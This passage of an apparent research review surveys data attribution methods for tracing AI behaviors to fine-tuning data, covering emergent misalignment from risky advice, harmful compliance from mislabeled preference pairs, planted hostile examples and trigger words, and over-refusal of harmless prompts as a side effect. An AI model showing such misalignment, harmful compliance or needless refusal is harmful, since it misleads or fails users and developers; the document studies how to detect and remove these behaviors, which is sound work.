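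The risk is probably small for Paulo and colleagues, because rankings from one category of questions carried over to the others. In the other study, the overlap affects the comparison between methods. Ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence both use the evaluation responses, while projection difference and the vector filter use only the persona direction and the training data. The two gradient methods therefore have an advantage they would not have on unseen questions, which makes the activation methods' good results on the opinions and medical data more impressive.

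The judge creates a second overlap. In the work on bad career advice, the same language model identifies the misaligned answers for the query and scores the retrained model. If it scores blunt answers too low, the query traces bluntness along with harm, the filter removes blunt training examples, and the retrained model scores better because it is less blunt. The agreement with GPT-4.1-mini makes a gross error unlikely, but two language models can share a bias. Human ratings of the retrained models' answers to a fresh set of questions would test for the effects of both overlaps. This would take little work compared with the retraining, because a few hundred answers per condition would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 40% and 55%.

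## Broad behaviors that survive the removal of high-influence examples

Developers often want to change a habit that a model picked up from ordinary fine-tuning data, such as hedging every answer. In an informal post published in July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported that data attribution did not help with most of the habits they studied.

### Seven habits from ordinary fine-tuning

Rosser and Lee started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had gone through pretraining and "mid-training" but not fine-tuning. Mid-training adds 100 billion tokens that concentrate on mathematics, code, instruction-following and reasoning. Repeated retraining on the developers' full fine-tuning data would have taken too much compute, so they trained rank-64 adapters on a 1% sample of about 25,000 documents that kept the proportions of the categories.

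A grader judged 49% of the resulting model's answers to be usable and in the role of an assistant, compared with 98% for the official fine-tuned model and 14.5% for the model before fine-tuning.

They then chose seven behaviors that seemed to appear with fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
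- leaning toward politically liberal answers
- leaning toward the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior they wrote 100 test questions and a scoring rubric, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied to the answers.

Four kinds of methods ranked the training documents. EK-FAC estimated each document's influence on a set of target queries. A linear probe learned to use activations to separate answers that strongly showed a behavior from answers that showed its opposite, all written by a larger OLMo model. The activation method measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's activations on each document, and compared the direction of that shift with the average shift on questions that bring out the behavior. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every document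 and rated it from −5 to 5.

### Removing documents, narrowing the data and editing it

Refusal was the only behavior that removing the most influential 10% of documents clearly weakened more than removing a random 10% did, and removing 25% gave similar results. Filtering with the ethical frameworks probe also appeared to work better than random removal, but it probably damaged the assistant's behavior in general. The model retrained after that filter behaved like the model before fine-tuning on every other measure too.

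The result for validating feelings is the most surprising, because so few documents are obvious sources of the behavior. Only about 50 documents (0.2%) combine "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern". A filter that deletes 2,500 documents could remove all 50, yet the retrained models told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. For both-sides framing, Rosser and Lee also removed documents in several steps based on the language model's ratings. The behavior declined, but it declined just as fast when they removed documents at random.

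These tests could have missed small effects. If a model shows a behavior in half of its answers, the rate measured on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so two models can differ by up to about 14 points by chance. The 5-point drop that Paulo and colleagues got from removing the top fifth of the bad career advice would have been too small to detect here. The tests do rule out Rosser and Lee's expectation that deleting a small set of documents would remove a behavior.

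They next trained adapters only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. These adapters still gave the model most of the seven behaviors, but bold text and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. When the team added back the quarter of documents that the probe or the language model had ranked highest for refusal, the coding-only model began to refuse. This is good causal evidence that a limited set of documents teaches refusal.

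In a third experiment, Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from the training documents instead of deleting the documents. The share of answers with bold text did not fall. A reader disputed this result in a comment on their post, objecting that the experiment had edited only the coding data. The reader reported a quick replication, done with Claude's help, in which removing bold from the right data did reduce its use. The replication also found that the model used bold 69% of the time before fine-tuning, whereas the post reported a rise from 29% to 96%. The higher starting rate would leave much less for training data to explain. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways.

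### The risky-finance check

A failure this broad could mean the ranking methods were broken. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat, a public data set. For each method, they removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest and retrained on the other half. GPT-4o then graded 100 answers to each of eight questions.

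| Method choosing the 6,000 documents | Share of the bad advice removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0 | 0.00% |

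The judge nearly matched the true labels, and the probe removed most of the misalignment. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 points, which is about one standard error with 800 answers per model, before counting any variation between training runs.

EK-FAC left fewer bad examples in the data than the activation method did, but the model trained on the remaining data was twice as misaligned. If its scores had picked out the most damaging advice, the bad examples that EK-FAC left behind should have been the milder ones.

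### Why EK-FAC did better elsewhere

This result conflicts with retraining tests by Paulo et al. and Kowal et al., in which filtering by influence clearly reduced misalignment. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

One factor is how much data was removed. Removing half of a data set that is half bad advice favors a method that only recognizes bad advice, which explains why the judge did so much better than the other methods. It doesn't explain why EK-FAC did worse than the activation method, which was slightly worse at recognizing bad advice.

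Another possible reason is that the source labels are the wrong target. Some risky advice may do no harm, and an influence method would be right to leave it in. That could explain why EK-FAC did poorly on the share of bad advice removed, but not why it also did poorly on the misalignment rate, which Rosser and Lee measured by retraining.

The design of the query is a more likely cause. Rosser and Lee describe a set of target queries without weighting them by judge score or subtracting harmless answers, so their scores probably also traced features that misaligned answers share with harmless ones. The data partly fit this explanation. EK-FAC placed 1,751 harmless conversations in its top half. If the scores of the good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width, finding 70.8% of the bad ones in the top half corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78. Paulo and colleagues used a score-centered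 query and reached 0.917 on their own half-bad data, which under the same assumption would put about 84% of the bad examples in the top half. So the two rankings probably differed in quality before any removal or retraining.

However, Kowal and colleagues also averaged plain response gradients for their ordinary influence scores, and filtering by those scores still reduced the "evil" trait in Qwen, so the choice of query can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also used different data, and Rosser and Lee don't discuss damping, so they may have used a poor damping value. Rerunning the risky-finance check with a score-centered query, and removing a fifth of the data as well as half, would separate most of these causes.

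### The doubts of 2024 and the replies

Li and colleagues had already raised doubts about influence functions on language models in 2024, when they tested them on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters and LoRA adapters. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and counted how often each method ranked a harmful example first for a harmful test answer. When half of the data was harmful, the influence methods succeeded more than 80% of the time. When 8% was harmful, the best of them succeeded 7.3% of the time on Llama 2, no better than a random pick. Comparing internal representations succeeded about 97% of the time on Llama 2 at every proportion of harmful data tested.

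In the team's own example, one influence method traced a test answer, a numbered guide to insider trading, to a numbered answer about recycling paper. The two texts share little besides their format, which suggests what went wrong.

Li and colleagues gave three reasons for the failures, of which uncertain convergence is the least controversial. Their argument about approximation error is weaker. They reason that an adapter's Hessian has low rank, so the curvature is zero in almost every direction and the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by $\lambda$. The curvature correction would then have no effect. But directions with exactly zero curvature add nothing to the scores anyway, and in the others the correction vanishes only if $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature. Whether it vanishes therefore depends on how researchers choose the damping, and is not a general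 property of large models.

Their third reason, which they considered the most fundamental, was that influence functions work through changes in the parameters, and these may not track changes in behavior. As evidence, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful and on harmless data. The parameters moved about 0.13 in both cases, but the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests changed by about 91 points after the harmful data and by 0.24 points after the harmless data. However, an influence score multiplies the movement by the query gradient, so two movements of equal length get very different scores if only one points toward harmful answers. The experiment shows that distance is a bad measure of behavior, but it doesn't reveal a flaw in the influence formula.

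The study also tested only two curvature methods, LiSSA and DataInf (a fast approximation designed for adapters), and not EK-FAC. Li and colleagues retrained on selected data in one experiment. In the others, they judged the methods by whether they found examples of the right category, not by how training on those examples affected the model.

Later work has answered some of the critique. Paulo and colleagues' filtering results show that gradient methods can predict the effects of retraining when every example belongs to the same category. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) used influence scores to weight examples of a concept when steering a model's activations toward it. They report that influence functions rank the examples very differently from activation-based methods and pick up information about the concept that the activations miss. Their goal was better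 steering, so this is indirect evidence about finding the causes of a behavior. But the risky-finance check supports Li and colleagues on sorting openly bad data from good, since activation-based methods did much better than EK-FAC.

### An effect spread over all the data, or a persona already in the model

Better influence scores would probably not have made the main experiment succeed, because the probe and the language model judge also failed there, even though both had passed the risky-finance check. Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviors through faint traces spread across nearly all the documents. Alternatively, the model may already have contained an assistant character with these habits, which fine-tuning on almost anything in an assistant's format brings out.

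Both explanations predict that a targeted filter will do no better than a random one. If 25,000 documents each contribute equally to a behavior, deleting any 10% of them weakens it by 10%. If any few thousand documents are enough to bring out the character, deleting 10% changes nothing.

Rosser and Lee favor the explanation that the model's character existed before fine-tuning, and several of their tests support it. Starting the model's reasoning with the word "Okay" made the model before fine-tuning behave more like the fine-tuned one, and for some behaviors this closed the whole gap. In another test, they cut off answers from the official fine-tuned model just before a behavior appeared and had the earlier model continue them. The earlier model went on to show most of the same behaviors. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught. The training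 data also fits this explanation, because mid-training already included Tulu 3, an instruction data set that the developers reused for fine-tuning.

They also repeated some experiments on a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training, which needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially at reducing the validation of feelings, and coding data alone brought out less of the full set of habits. Both changes would be expected if mid-training had built the character. But filtered models that scored lower on a behavior often scored lower as assistants too, so part of the improvement may come from filtering having made the models worse overall.

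Research on harmful characters provides separate evidence that they exist in a model before anyone trains it on bad data. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models only on harmless answers, then strengthened single sparse autoencoder features. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature tied to "uncensored" or "evil" assistants made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice never made more than 35% misaligned in any of their models. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. No one has shown the same for a habit like both-sides framing, though the method would carry over.

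Validating feelings fits neither explanation well. Rosser and Lee's tests indicate that the model learned this habit during fine-tuning, and the coding-only model showed less of it, so the cause should lie in particular documents, but filtering still failed. The rankings may have missed those documents. The judge was instructed to ignore a document's topic and look for signs such as deference and hedging, which would not obviously identify a kind reply to someone in distress.

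Changing which model wrote the training data would be a sharper test. Two models with opposite habits, one that always presents both sides and one that never does, could write solutions to the same coding problems. If faint traces in the data carry the habit, a model fine-tuned on the solutions should behave like the model that wrote them. This is possible in principle, and Vetter and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between models through data that seemed unrelated to those traits. If the habit belongs to a character the model already had before fine-tuning, it should appear whichever model wrote the solutions.

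### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that a behavior can exist in a model before training and still respond to filtering. They studied OLMo 2's tendency to comply with harmful requests when the prompt also contains a distraction, such as "no more than 50 words". The developers had trained the 7B model on 378,341 preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. After this training, the model complied in 7.63% of answers to 120 such prompts, up from close to zero before it.

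The method averages the difference in activations between harmful and harmless answers to 150 prompts that trigger the behavior. It then ranks each training pair by how closely the activation difference between its two answers matches the direction of that average. The highest-ranked pairs were removed, and the entire preference training was repeated.

| Pairs removed | Random | Gradient similarity (LESS) | Language model judge | Activation direction |
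|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.78% | 3.75% | 3.48% | 5.13% |
| 12,000 | 8.18% | 3.10% | 3.90% | 3.30% |
| 30,000 | 6.67% | 5.78% | 3.61% | 2.86% |

Removing 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data, cut the behavior by more than 60% and left scores on mathematics and instruction-following about the same. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut it further, to 1.66%, but lowered mathematics scores somewhat. The activation ranking cost about $30 to compute, against $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. The gradient method was better than the activation direction for small removals and much worse for the largest one. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradients become noisy for examples less like the query, but they did not test this or run EK-FAC. The random column ranges from 6.67% to 8.18%, which gives a rough idea of how much of any difference is noise.

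Filtering worked because the automated grading had mislabeled many of the top-ranked pairs, marking an answer that complied with a harmful request as preferred over one that refused. The behavior therefore came from identifiable mistakes that were absent from most of the data. However, the model already had the capacity for it before preference training, since adding the activation direction at that stage raised its compliance on such prompts from 0% to 29%.

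Whether a character already exists in the model may matter less than how much of the data brings it out. Nearly every fine-tuning document shows an assistant answering a user, so removing 10% of the data can't keep the general assistant character from appearing. Few documents show an assistant giving in to a harmful request. Refusal, the one habit that Rosser and Lee could filter out, also depends on a small share of the data. Xiao and Aranguri studied only one behavior in one family of models, and they note that nobody has tested their method on supervised fine-tuning.

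### Rewriting the answers instead of removing them

Luo and colleagues, citing Rosser and Lee as well as Li and colleagues, propose a different reason for the weak results. They argue that influence scores might find the right examples, but that deleting those examples or giving them extra weight is a poor way to use them. They tested this by keeping the prompts of the selected examples and rewriting the answers.

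Their main target was abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They ranked the fine-tuning data of four open models with EK-FAC and selected 2.5% from the top and 2.5% from the bottom. Then they retrained after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their answers, and ran each intervention on random examples for comparison. They kept the training data in the same order, so reshuffling could not cause differences between runs.

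Deleting examples and doubling their weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Changing the weight to other values produced no consistent trend. Rewriting the answers into abstentions had much larger effects. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
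|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also abstained wrongly more often, though the balance between the two kinds of error was better than after rewriting random examples. On OLMo 2 1B, EK-FAC selected better examples to rewrite than gradient similarity, training loss or a probe for unanswerable questions. Many of the examples the probe ranked highest already contained an abstention, so rewriting them changed little.

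The experiment shows that influence scores can identify good places to edit a data set, but not that the selected examples caused the original behavior. Luo and colleagues say that rewriting should not count as a test of the influence formula, because a new answer has a new gradient. Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking worked, as did ranking them by absolute score. The scores seem to identify prompts relevant to abstention, whatever the model learned from their original answers.

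The evidence on safety refusal is more mixed. Rewriting OLMo 2 7B's top-ranked training answers to comply with harmful requests cut its score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.33, but rewriting random answers cut it to 0.35. On another benchmark, HarmBench, rewriting the top-ranked answers had a larger effect, cutting the score from 0.84 to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random answers. Rewriting top-ranked answers into refusals made the model safer but halved its score on a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

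Luo and colleagues expect the method to work best for behaviors with a clear opposite to write into the data, which many personas lack. Emergent misalignment from bad advice may be an exception, because the career-advice questions come with correct answers. A researcher could substitute those answers in the most influential fifth of the examples and compare the result with doing the same in a random fifth.

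## Whether rankings hold across seeds, runs and models

Training the same model twice on the same 5,900 pieces of career advice gives two different models, because the adapters start from random values and the examples arrive in a random order. Influence scores computed from the two models differ too. The ranking of the same data can also change with the answers sampled from the model for the query, the settings of the approximation (such as the damping), and the choice of model. An auditor who wants to name the examples behind a persona needs to know how much each of these affects the ranking.

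### Agreement between two seeds

Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from different seeds of the same model. The query uses answers sampled from each seed's fine-tuned model, so these figures probably reflect some variation in the sampled answers as well as in training.

To make the correlation between two runs' scores useful to an auditor, the table converts it into the share of one run's highest-scoring examples that are also among the other run's highest. The calculation assumes that the scores are jointly normal, meaning that each run's scores follow a bell curve and the two sets are related by a straight line plus noise.

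| Correlation | Shared part of the top fifth (1,180 examples) | Shared part of the top 1% (59 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 20% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 38% |
| 0.85 | 69% | 45% |

At a correlation of 0.8, two runs share about 65% of their top fifth, so two audits that each flag 1,180 examples would agree on about 770. Agreement is worse at the very top, where changing the seed would replace more than half of the 59 highest-scoring examples. The top ten, which someone might read to look for a common feature, would probably change too.

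Most of the disagreement is about examples near the cutoff. By the same calculation, only one or two of the 1,180 examples in one run's top fifth would fall in the other run's bottom fifth. The top fifth averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in its own run and 1.1 in the other, so a filter built from one seed's scores should have about 80% of the effect that the formula predicts for a filter built from the new seed's own scores. This fits the clear shifts in misalignment that Paulo and colleagues measured when they retrained with several seeds. Scores this stable are good enough for choosing a fifth of the data to remove, but not for identifying a particular example as the cause of a shift.

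The behavior can also change with the seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models on one instruction data set with three random seeds and measured cognitive biases, such as irrational preferences. Some bias scores were consistent across seeds, but others ranged from near zero to much higher depending on the seed. Scores averaged over the seeds correlated strongly with the biases of the fully fine-tuned model. If a seed produces a model that barely shows the persona's trait, the query is also poor, because few of the model's sampled answers are bad enough to contrast with the rest.

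### What a score from one run estimates

The usual derivation of influence functions treats training as a procedure that always returns the same parameters. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat it as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and they ask how that distribution depends on the data. Let $F$ be the behavior $f$ after a random training run on all the data, and $F_{-m}$ the same quantity after a run without example $z_m$. The influence of the example is then some measure of the difference between the two distributions:

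| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean influence | $\mathbb{E}[F]-\mathbb{E}[F_{-m}]$ |
| Variance influence | $\mathrm{Var}(F_{-m})-\mathrm{Var}(F)$ |
| Wasserstein influence | the least root-mean-square distance that outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other |

Mean influence and Wasserstein influence can disagree. Suppose every run on the full data gives a misalignment rate of 45%, but after removing one training example, half of the runs give 30% and half give 60%. The example's mean influence is zero, but its Wasserstein influence is 15 percentage points. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder version of this in a small regression problem, where removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but sharply increased its spread. A developer who trains a model only once might care about the spread as much as the average.

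They also prove a result about what influence functions approximate. Take a model from a run on the full data, with final parameters $\theta$, and shift it:

$$\theta'=\theta+\frac1N\,H^{+}\nabla L(z_m,\theta).$$

Here $H^{+}$ is the inverse of the Hessian restricted to directions with nonzero curvature. Under their assumptions, $\theta'$ is approximately a draw from the distribution of models trained without $z_m$. The proof shows that the exact derivative of a long run of stochastic gradient descent converges to the influence function plus a component in the zero-curvature directions. Unlike the classical derivation, it doesn't require the loss to have a single lowest point. A second proof reaches a similar conclusion by modeling the final parameters as random draws that favor low loss.

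The assumptions still exclude a short adapter run. The first proof requires training to converge to a local minimum with step sizes that shrink but add up to infinity, and the career-advice run stops long before it converges. In a test on predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the influence function and the derivative of the run reached about 0.9 only late in training.

On this view, two seeds can give different scores for the same example and both be correct, because each score describes how one model would have changed. The average over seeds estimates the mean influence, which is what matters to someone who will retrain with a new seed. The LDS also measures mean influence if researchers average each retraining result over seeds.

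Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer the complaint that influence functions fail to predict the effect of deleting one example. They argue that the effect exists but that training noise hides it. In the career-advice data, removing the top 1,180 examples lowered misalignment by about 5 points, an average of 0.004 points per example. If the misalignment rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting an effect that small at two standard errors would take about four million runs with the example and four million without. Nobody can check the score of a single example this way, so tests of accuracy have to use groups.

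### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, define influence by how easily an observer could tell from the result of training whether an example had been in the data. The observer can wrongly conclude that the example was missing, with probability $\alpha$, or fail to notice that it was missing, with probability $\beta$. If the example has no influence, the observer can only guess, and $\beta=1-\alpha$. Otherwise both errors can be small at once. The influence is

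$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If the observer can hold $\alpha$ to 5% and $\beta$ to 20%, $\mu$ is about 2.5, meaning that the two sets of outcomes look like bell curves 2.5 standard deviations apart.

Two examples can have the same average effect on accuracy and still differ in how much they matter. Panda and colleagues imagine that removing one example always changes accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another changes it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Someone who trains once would notice only the first effect, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best would care more about the second. They argue that because training consists of many similar steps, comparing training with and without an example approaches a comparison between two bell curves, just as sums of random numbers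 approach a bell curve. All the examples can then be ranked by the single number $\mu$.

Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so their algorithm, f-INE, collects its samples within a training run. On a language model, it uses 100 checkpoints:

1. At each checkpoint, compute the average similarity between the test gradient and the gradients of a random batch that includes the example.
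2. Do the same for a random batch that leaves it out.
3. Subtract the corresponding values from a second, auxiliary model, which reduces trends common to both models.
4. Try every threshold for separating the two sets of values, and keep the $\mu$ of largest magnitude.

The spread in these samples comes from different training steps, which are used in place of different runs. To test this substitution, Panda and colleagues compared scores across three seeds. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a small instruction data set with 50 added examples that were subtly hostile to Joe Biden, and did the same for abortion. They compared f-INE with LESS, which averages gradient cosine similarity over checkpoints. For each training example, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its score across seeds divided by the absolute value of its mean. Averaged over the whole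 data set, this was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS.

That figure probably overstates the gain in stability. The coefficient of variation becomes huge when the mean is close to zero, and f-INE keeps the largest value over many thresholds, which pushes its scores away from zero. For example, one hostile story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 under f-INE and 0.04 under LESS. A low coefficient also doesn't guarantee a stable order. Three examples with scores of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6, each varying by 0.1, have coefficients of about 4% but can easily swap places. The result therefore can't be compared with the correlations that Paulo and colleagues report.

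The retrieval test is better evidence. For the Biden data, f-INE placed more than 60% of the hostile examples in its top 20%, compared with 44% for LESS. Panda and colleagues didn't run influence functions on the language model because they thought it would take too much computation at that size. On handwritten digits, f-INE selected more consistent sets of examples than influence functions did when only the order of the data changed.

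### Averaging scores over runs

The simplest way to reduce seed noise is to compute the scores on several models and average them. If each run's scores are a common ranking plus independent noise, and two single runs have a correlation of $\rho$, then two averages of $k$ runs each have a correlation of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

If single runs correlate with each other at 0.8, averages of three runs would correlate at 0.92 and share about 78% of their top fifth. Averages of five would correlate at 0.95 and share about 83%.

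Averaging also improves accuracy, as the LDS results for ASTRA showed, but Wang and colleagues found that it helped EK-FAC less. This is probably because EK-FAC makes the same assumptions about layers and tokens in every run, so averaging doesn't remove the part of its error that repeats. More seeds make an EK-FAC ranking more repeatable but not much more accurate.

*Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) looked for substitutes for independent runs that need less compute. One was to train a single model and then fine-tune three adapters on it. With the TRAK attribution method on a music generation model, this reached about the same LDS as five independent models with 78% less training time.

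Adapter fine-tunes already have this advantage because all the seeds share the frozen model. For the career-advice data, each seed takes one epoch of training plus the equivalent of three or four for EK-FAC, so five seeds take 20 to 25 epochs. That is similar to the 19 epochs needed to retrain 24 models on filtered data. A study that already trains several unfiltered models as its baseline can use those for scoring instead of training more.

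### A ranking that repeats without being right

Ranking the career advice examples by length gives the same order in every run, but length barely predicts the effect of removing an example. Agreement between seeds is therefore a necessary check on a noisy method, but by itself it is not evidence of accuracy.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) studies a more realistic case from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own training responses and a reward favors some of them. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". A short supervised warm-up taught the model the association, and a bonus reward early in training strengthened it. Because the responses that received the bonus were known, attribution methods could be checked against them. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the bonus responses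 weakened the behavior on all three seeds, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

Nautiyal's testing software, BehaviorTrace, compared several gradient methods, though not EK-FAC. When these methods ranked whole training steps, they found the rewarded responses more than four times as often as chance on every seed. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone did about as well, and it matched or beat the best method on two of the three seeds. The training algorithm updates the model on a prompt only when the responses to it earn different rewards, and the bonus made rewards differ. So the gradient methods consistently found the steps where the model was learning something, rather than the responses that taught the behavior.

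Within a step, the results depended on the seed. The table shows the behavior's strength on 20 test prompts and how well two measures separated responses with the behavior from those without it. Chance is 0.5, and the scores control for response fluency.

| Seed | Strength of behavior | Gradient direction (AUC) | Gradient size only (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
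| 2 | 0.70 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The gradient's direction appeared to carry no information in seed 0 and all of the information in seed 1. Sampling fresh responses from the seed 1 model lowered its direction score to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance, so resampling alone was enough to reverse the seed 1 result. The confidence intervals within each run did not capture this variation because they assume one model and one set of responses.

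One signal repeated across all three seeds for a better reason. The gradient of the trigger tokens pointed in a similar direction to a query built from real responses containing the trigger. Averaging over a whole response probably hid this signal, because the trigger was only a few tokens long. This may not hold for a persona, which is spread over many more tokens.

These results are a reason to be cautious about single runs, but only a rough guide to how unstable the career-advice rankings are. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same examples for every seed, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates new ones. Nautiyal also studied only one small model, measured the planted behavior when it was nearly saturated, and used new responses because the training logs did not include the original text.

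A method's settings can change a ranking more than the seed does. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) scored 200 fine-tuning examples by how a training step on each would change a simple linear model of when Llama 3.2 3B refuses. Dividing the scores by the length of the gradient produced a ranking that correlated at −0.80 with the original and reversed the expected order of harmful and harmless examples. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) likewise found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot, even with an exact inverse. If a researcher holds such settings fixed, rankings will agree well across seeds even when the settings are poor.

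Few studies compare influence estimates with true retraining across training setups. An early one, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with four optimizers, then retrained it without each of the 40 most influential examples in turn. The correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.72 ± 0.04, but the rank correlation was only 0.56 ± 0.11. Accuracy was therefore moderate but fairly repeatable for the one test image used.

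### Using another model's scores

Rankings agree much less between models than between seeds. Paulo and colleagues compared gradient similarity scores from OLMo 3 7B and ten Qwen and Llama models on the same training examples. On the car advice, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and education advice, some pairs had negative correlations, and on the education advice these pairs often included one of the smaller Llama models.

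Seed noise can't explain all of the disagreement between models. If two models had the same underlying ranking and each model's scores correlated at 0.8 across seeds, the two models' scores would also correlate at about 0.8. Two models whose scores correlate at 0.3 to 0.6 would share between a third and a half of their top-scoring fifth of examples, compared with 20% by chance. A negative correlation means that examples with higher scores in one model tend to have lower scores in the other. It doesn't mean that bad advice improves either model, and every model the team tested became misaligned on all three data sets.

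The team then used one model's scores to filter another model's training data. For OLMo 3 7B, filtering with its own scores worked best for both lowering and raising misalignment. Scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B usually produced a smaller gap in misalignment between removing the top fifth of the data and removing the bottom fifth. The same was true when Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B was the model being retrained. Scores from other models still had an effect, which shows that the models share some of what makes an example harmful.

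Model family and size did not predict well which scores would transfer. Some of the best scores for a Qwen or Llama model came from the other family. Within Qwen 2.5, scores from the 14B model transferred best to the 7B model, but they produced only half the filtering gap that the 7B model's own scores did. Paulo and colleagues caution that the lack of a family pattern may come from quirks in how they compute influence.

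*Small-to-Large Generalization: Data Influences Models Consistently Across Scale* (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It used attribution scores from small models to choose pretraining data for a large one, then measured the large model's accuracy at completing passages and answering questions. Pretraining data vary widely in subject and quality, so the same documents could plausibly help models of different sizes with reading comprehension. The 5,900 pieces of bad advice are all short answers of the same kind, so the differences between them are subtler and may depend more on each model's earlier training. A developer filtering a data set like this one should compute the scores on the model that will be trained on it.

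### Single examples and groups

Two near-identical examples can trade places in a ranking while their combined influence stays the same, so scores for groups should be more stable than scores for single examples. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measured the difference for models that learn from artificial tasks to make predictions from tables. The researchers recorded which process had generated each task, then compared rankings across seeds and checkpoints, both for single tasks and for tasks grouped by process.

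| Method | Stability for single tasks | Stability for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn (gradient products summed over checkpoints) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Grouping helped every method, but only a little. Independent noise in the task scores should mostly cancel within a large group, so the small gain suggests that changing the seed shifts the scores of related tasks together, or that the groups differ from one another less than single tasks do. *From Behavior to Provenance* also points out that influence functions and TracIn can each be stable yet identify different tasks as important, because they define influence differently.

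*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which subject areas contributed most and least during language model pretraining. The patterns were broadly consistent across three seeds of models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Runs that differed only in their starting parameters were very similar, while changing the order of the data seemed to matter somewhat more. One of the 410-million-parameter runs had a training failure and showed a different pattern.

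Grouping by subject would help little with the career advice, because every example has the same subject and nobody has found a property that explains which ones do the most harm. Examples can instead be grouped by rank, as they already are in the retraining tests. A researcher could check whether these groups are stable without retraining on filtered data. They would sort the examples into tenths by one seed's scores, then average another seed's scores within each tenth. If the two seeds' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the averages should fall steadily from the top tenth to the bottom and span about 80% of the range of the first seed's averages. If they don't, the filter probably reflects quirks of one run.
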